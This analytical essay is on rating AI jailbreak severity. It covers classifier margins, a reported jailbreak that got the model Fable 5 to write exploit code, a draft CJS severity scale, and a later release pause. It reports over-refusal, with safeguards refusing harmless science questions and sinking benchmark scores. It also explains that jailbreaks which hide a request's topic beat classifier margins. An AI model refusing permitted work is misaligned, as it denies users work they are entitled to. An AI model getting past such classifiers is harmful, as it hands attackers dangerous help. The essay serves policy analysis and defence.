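Suppose a classifier gives each request a danger score from 0 to 100, and Anthropic wants to stop everything above 70. To be safe, it sets the classifier to block everything above 40. The requests between 40 and 70 are the margin. Someone finds a jailbreak that makes any request look 20 points less dangerous. A request that should score 55 scores 35 and gets through, but the classifier still blocks one that should score 80, because it scores 60.

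This jailbreak has beaten the classifier without reaching anything dangerous, which would require lowering scores by more than 30 points. Without the margin, the same 20-point jailbreak would have let through every request scoring between 70 and 90.

A margin therefore protects well against jailbreaks that somewhat lower a classifier's score, but much less against those that hide what the conversation is about, because even the most dangerous request may then score near zero.

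Anthropic classes all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by 30 June as minor. This category covers the margin, meaning requests that the classifiers block only as a precaution, and sometimes the ambiguous requests beyond it. The exploit code in the Amazon case fits poorly here. In its July list of uses, Anthropic classes exploit development as a "high-risk" activity that the classifiers should block, so Fable 5's answer went past the margin. Anthropic can still call the jailbreak minor because weaker models could write the same code, but then it is judging how much the answer helps an attacker, not what kind of request got past the classifier.

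### The cost of closing the gap

The new classifier misses the Amazon technique less than 1% of the time, and Anthropic says when it does, the information the model gives may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The figure covers one known technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would do against a different one.

Anthropic's announcement gives no figure for the extra false positives. When the classifier flags a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, so a user affected by a false positive usually still gets an answer, though a weaker one.

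Moussouris had warned that nobody could "meaningfully" fix the behaviour without making the model worse for defenders. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she points out that debugging is defenders' daily work, and that most organisations that need help will never qualify for Mythos 5. She was too pessimistic about whether Anthropic could block the technique, but right that blocking it would make the model worse for defenders.

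Other false positives on Fable 5 came from its science safeguards. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* judged Fable 5's filters almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that Fable 5's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when testers counted refusals as wrong answers. This moved it from second place to 94th.

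The effect was much smaller on a test of practical tasks. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it did itself, and Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of those the safeguards handed to it. The combined pass rate was 22.0%, which implies that the safeguards handed over about 15% of the tasks. Ordinary users of Fable 5 may hardly have noticed the safeguards, while a biologist could have found the model close to useless.

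Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a later update that triggers on far fewer harmless biology requests. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, with safeguards that Anthropic calls as strong as its predecessor's. If Anthropic is right, many of the earlier refusals gave no extra protection, and a more accurate classifier can work with a smaller margin.

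### A scale for severity

During the June dispute, the industry had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published an early version in July. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale covers only hacking. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below.

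The level depends on four scores. The table shows what each score measures and how each side's account of the Amazon jailbreak would affect it. These assessments are illustrative, not official ratings.

| Axis | What it measures | Anthropic's and Moussouris's account | Officials' account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | None, because weaker models find the same flaws | Very large, because it opens the model's full hacking abilities |
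| Breadth | How many different offensive tasks it works on | Narrow | Broad |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill with AI it takes to turn the method into an attack | Limited by several manual steps | Not stated |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the method | High once the press had described it | High once the press had described it |

A jailbreak gets the top score for capability gain, 4, if it provides expert-level answers or greatly speeds up experts' work, and misuse would have severe consequences. It scores lower if it produces many wrong answers among the right ones, because the attacker needs expertise to tell them apart. A technique gets 0 for breadth if it works on only one vulnerability, and 0 for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it secret.

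The sum of the four scores determines a provisional level. Anthropic lets assessors raise this level but not lower it. They can raise it if a single output is dangerous enough by itself, such as a serious and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software. They can also raise it if the jailbreak will take a long time to fix or becomes much worse when combined with other known weaknesses.

One of Anthropic's examples is Log4Shell, a critical flaw made public in December 2021 in widely used logging software. If someone jailbreaks a present-day model and gets it to find this flaw, the capability gain is 0, because every security scanner already detects it. Under the draft, a 0 on this axis ends the scoring, and the jailbreak is CJS-0 however easy or well known it is. A jailbreak that produced the same behaviour in December 2021, before any other tool could find the flaw, would have scored higher.

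By the same rule, the Amazon jailbreak is CJS-0 if Anthropic's account is right, and probably near the top of the scale if the officials' account is right. The scale can't settle that dispute, but it shows that the two sides would have to establish what the jailbreak lets an attacker do that other tools don't.

### Universality as one axis of four

The breadth axis corresponds to universality. A universal jailbreak would score very high on it but still be rated CJS-0 if the model's answers were no better than what attackers can already get. A narrow jailbreak could reach a high level if it revealed one new flaw in software that runs on millions of machines. Rating jailbreaks this way suits hacking better than a test that counts only universal jailbreaks, because a hacker may need only one exploit.

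It also changes what a company should look for, because the scale might rate a narrow jailbreak as critical even if a bounty for universal jailbreaks would not reward it. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a channel for reports of any potential hacking jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that this channel is open but unpaid, while the programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is much more closed. They attribute the difference to outside pressure after the June order, not to the severity of the risks.

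On an exponential scale, adding scores works much like multiplying the factors they represent. Multiplication makes sense here because a jailbreak that nobody can obtain does no harm, however powerful it is. If each point represented a threefold increase in risk, two extra points would mean nine times the risk. Adding the scores works only if a point represents about the same increase in risk on every axis.

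Adding the scores can also give very different jailbreaks the same total. For example, with invented scores, an easy, well-known jailbreak that helps attackers slightly might get 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7. A secret one that greatly helps experts might get 4 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 7. The company should fix the first at once because people can already use it. The second would be much more dangerous if it leaked, but the company may have time to develop a better fix. Anyone who has to act on a rating therefore needs all four scores as well as the level.

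### When the score depends on rival models

Measuring capability gain against existing tools is a sensible way to decide what to fix first. If anyone can get the same answer from a free model, blocking it on Fable 5 protects nobody and takes a useful tool away from defenders. But the same comparison makes one company's rating depend on its competitors' safeguards.

Suppose two companies have equally capable models, and no other tool can match them. A jailbreak for the first model gets a high score. Later, someone publishes a jailbreak for the second. If the jailbroken first model counts as an existing tool, the second jailbreak gives attackers nothing new and is CJS-0. The first jailbreak could also be reassessed as CJS-0, because attackers could now use the second model instead. Both jailbreaks would then be "informational", although attackers have gained new abilities.

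One way to avoid this is to count only what rival models do without a jailbreak. Anthropic made that comparison on 12 June, when it said other models could find the reported flaws without a jailbreak. The scale would need to make that comparison a firm rule. Even then, ratings would fall whenever a careless company released a capable model with weak safeguards. Moussouris expected many open-weight and foreign models to match Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within months. If she was right, a jailbreak rated critical in June might receive a very low rating by winter.

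Comparing a model with its rivals shows how dangerous a jailbreak is today, but because those rivals keep changing, the comparison also hides whether the safeguards are working. A classifier that misses requests other models would answer may also miss requests they couldn't. To judge whether the classifier can be trusted with the next model, evaluators should check it against what it was supposed to block, whatever other companies' models do.

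The choice of comparison matters too. Five of the eight models that Anthropic used to check the exploit code were its own. That didn't matter here because all eight succeeded, but a company that picks the comparison after seeing the jailbreak can usually find a favourable one. It may also be easier to confirm a flaw than to find it. If testers give a weaker model only the few lines of code that they know contain the flaw, its success doesn't show that it would have found the flaw in a large program.

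### Who uses the scale

By November the idea had spread beyond Anthropic's partners. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had proposed rating jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of use. The forum's backing makes several companies more likely to use the same terms, but the proposal does not oblige them to publish ratings or act on them.

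Ferreira and *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (Resilient Cyber) both compare the idea of rating jailbreaks with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams have used for two decades to rate the severity of software flaws. Security teams use a separate system, EPSS, to estimate the chance that attackers will soon exploit a flaw. The CJS scale combines both kinds of information in one number. EPSS can use records of past attacks, but no comparable public record exists for jailbreaks, so scores for ease and discoverability will depend largely on judgement.

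None of these ratings bind the US government. An executive order of 2 June asks companies to share their most advanced models with the government up to 30 days before release. The order is voluntary, and according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it deliberately avoids a licensing system. But Kessler told Congress that companies now know the government has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow it, so a company that ignores the order risks a letter like the one Anthropic received.

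Members of Congress objected to how the government had used this power. In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), published by Representative Liccardo's office, they called it a significant new application of export law that raised questions for the whole industry. At Kessler's hearing, Representative Gregory Meeks complained about major policies being imposed on single companies through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone. Kessler confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications, do not have to approve such letters.

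Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants the law to require a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. It warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt almost all new releases across the industry. That is right if every narrow jailbreak counts, since testers find them in every system. The government could answer that it acts only when a model is unusually capable, but it has not published a capability threshold either.

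After the dispute, Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks. It also set up a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. Officials should hear about the next serious jailbreak from Anthropic itself, but the company still decides which ones are significant enough to report.

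### The November pause

Five months later, on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic was pausing general releases of its own models. The pause delayed some launches and, according to the passage quoted by CyberScoop, is to last until Anthropic can improve its misuse classifiers, which fell short of the standard it thinks more capable models require.

Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 three weeks earlier and described its safeguards as strong. The two positions are compatible, because the same jailbreak gives an attacker more help when the model is more capable. On the CJS scale, the capability gain score would rise even if the classifiers were just as hard to bypass as before.

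Amodei's statement does not define the standard. It gives no minimum number of red-teaming hours, no maximum attack success rate and no CJS level that would rule out a release. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the current version of which the company says took effect on 8 July, does set a minimum for the weapons classifiers, but it only requires them to be at least as robust as the first Constitutional Classifiers. The standard behind the pause is presumably higher, and Anthropic has apparently not published it.

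The pause costs Anthropic money, so it is stronger evidence of concern than a promise would be. But outsiders can't tell how far the classifiers fell short, and they won't be able to check whether the classifiers improved or the standard changed when Anthropic resumes releases. Evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture now have what CyberScoop calls "employee-like access" to Anthropic's models and may be able to judge this. Amodei suggested that Congress could give a federal AI centre the power to decide when a pause is warranted, which would require the government to state its own standard.
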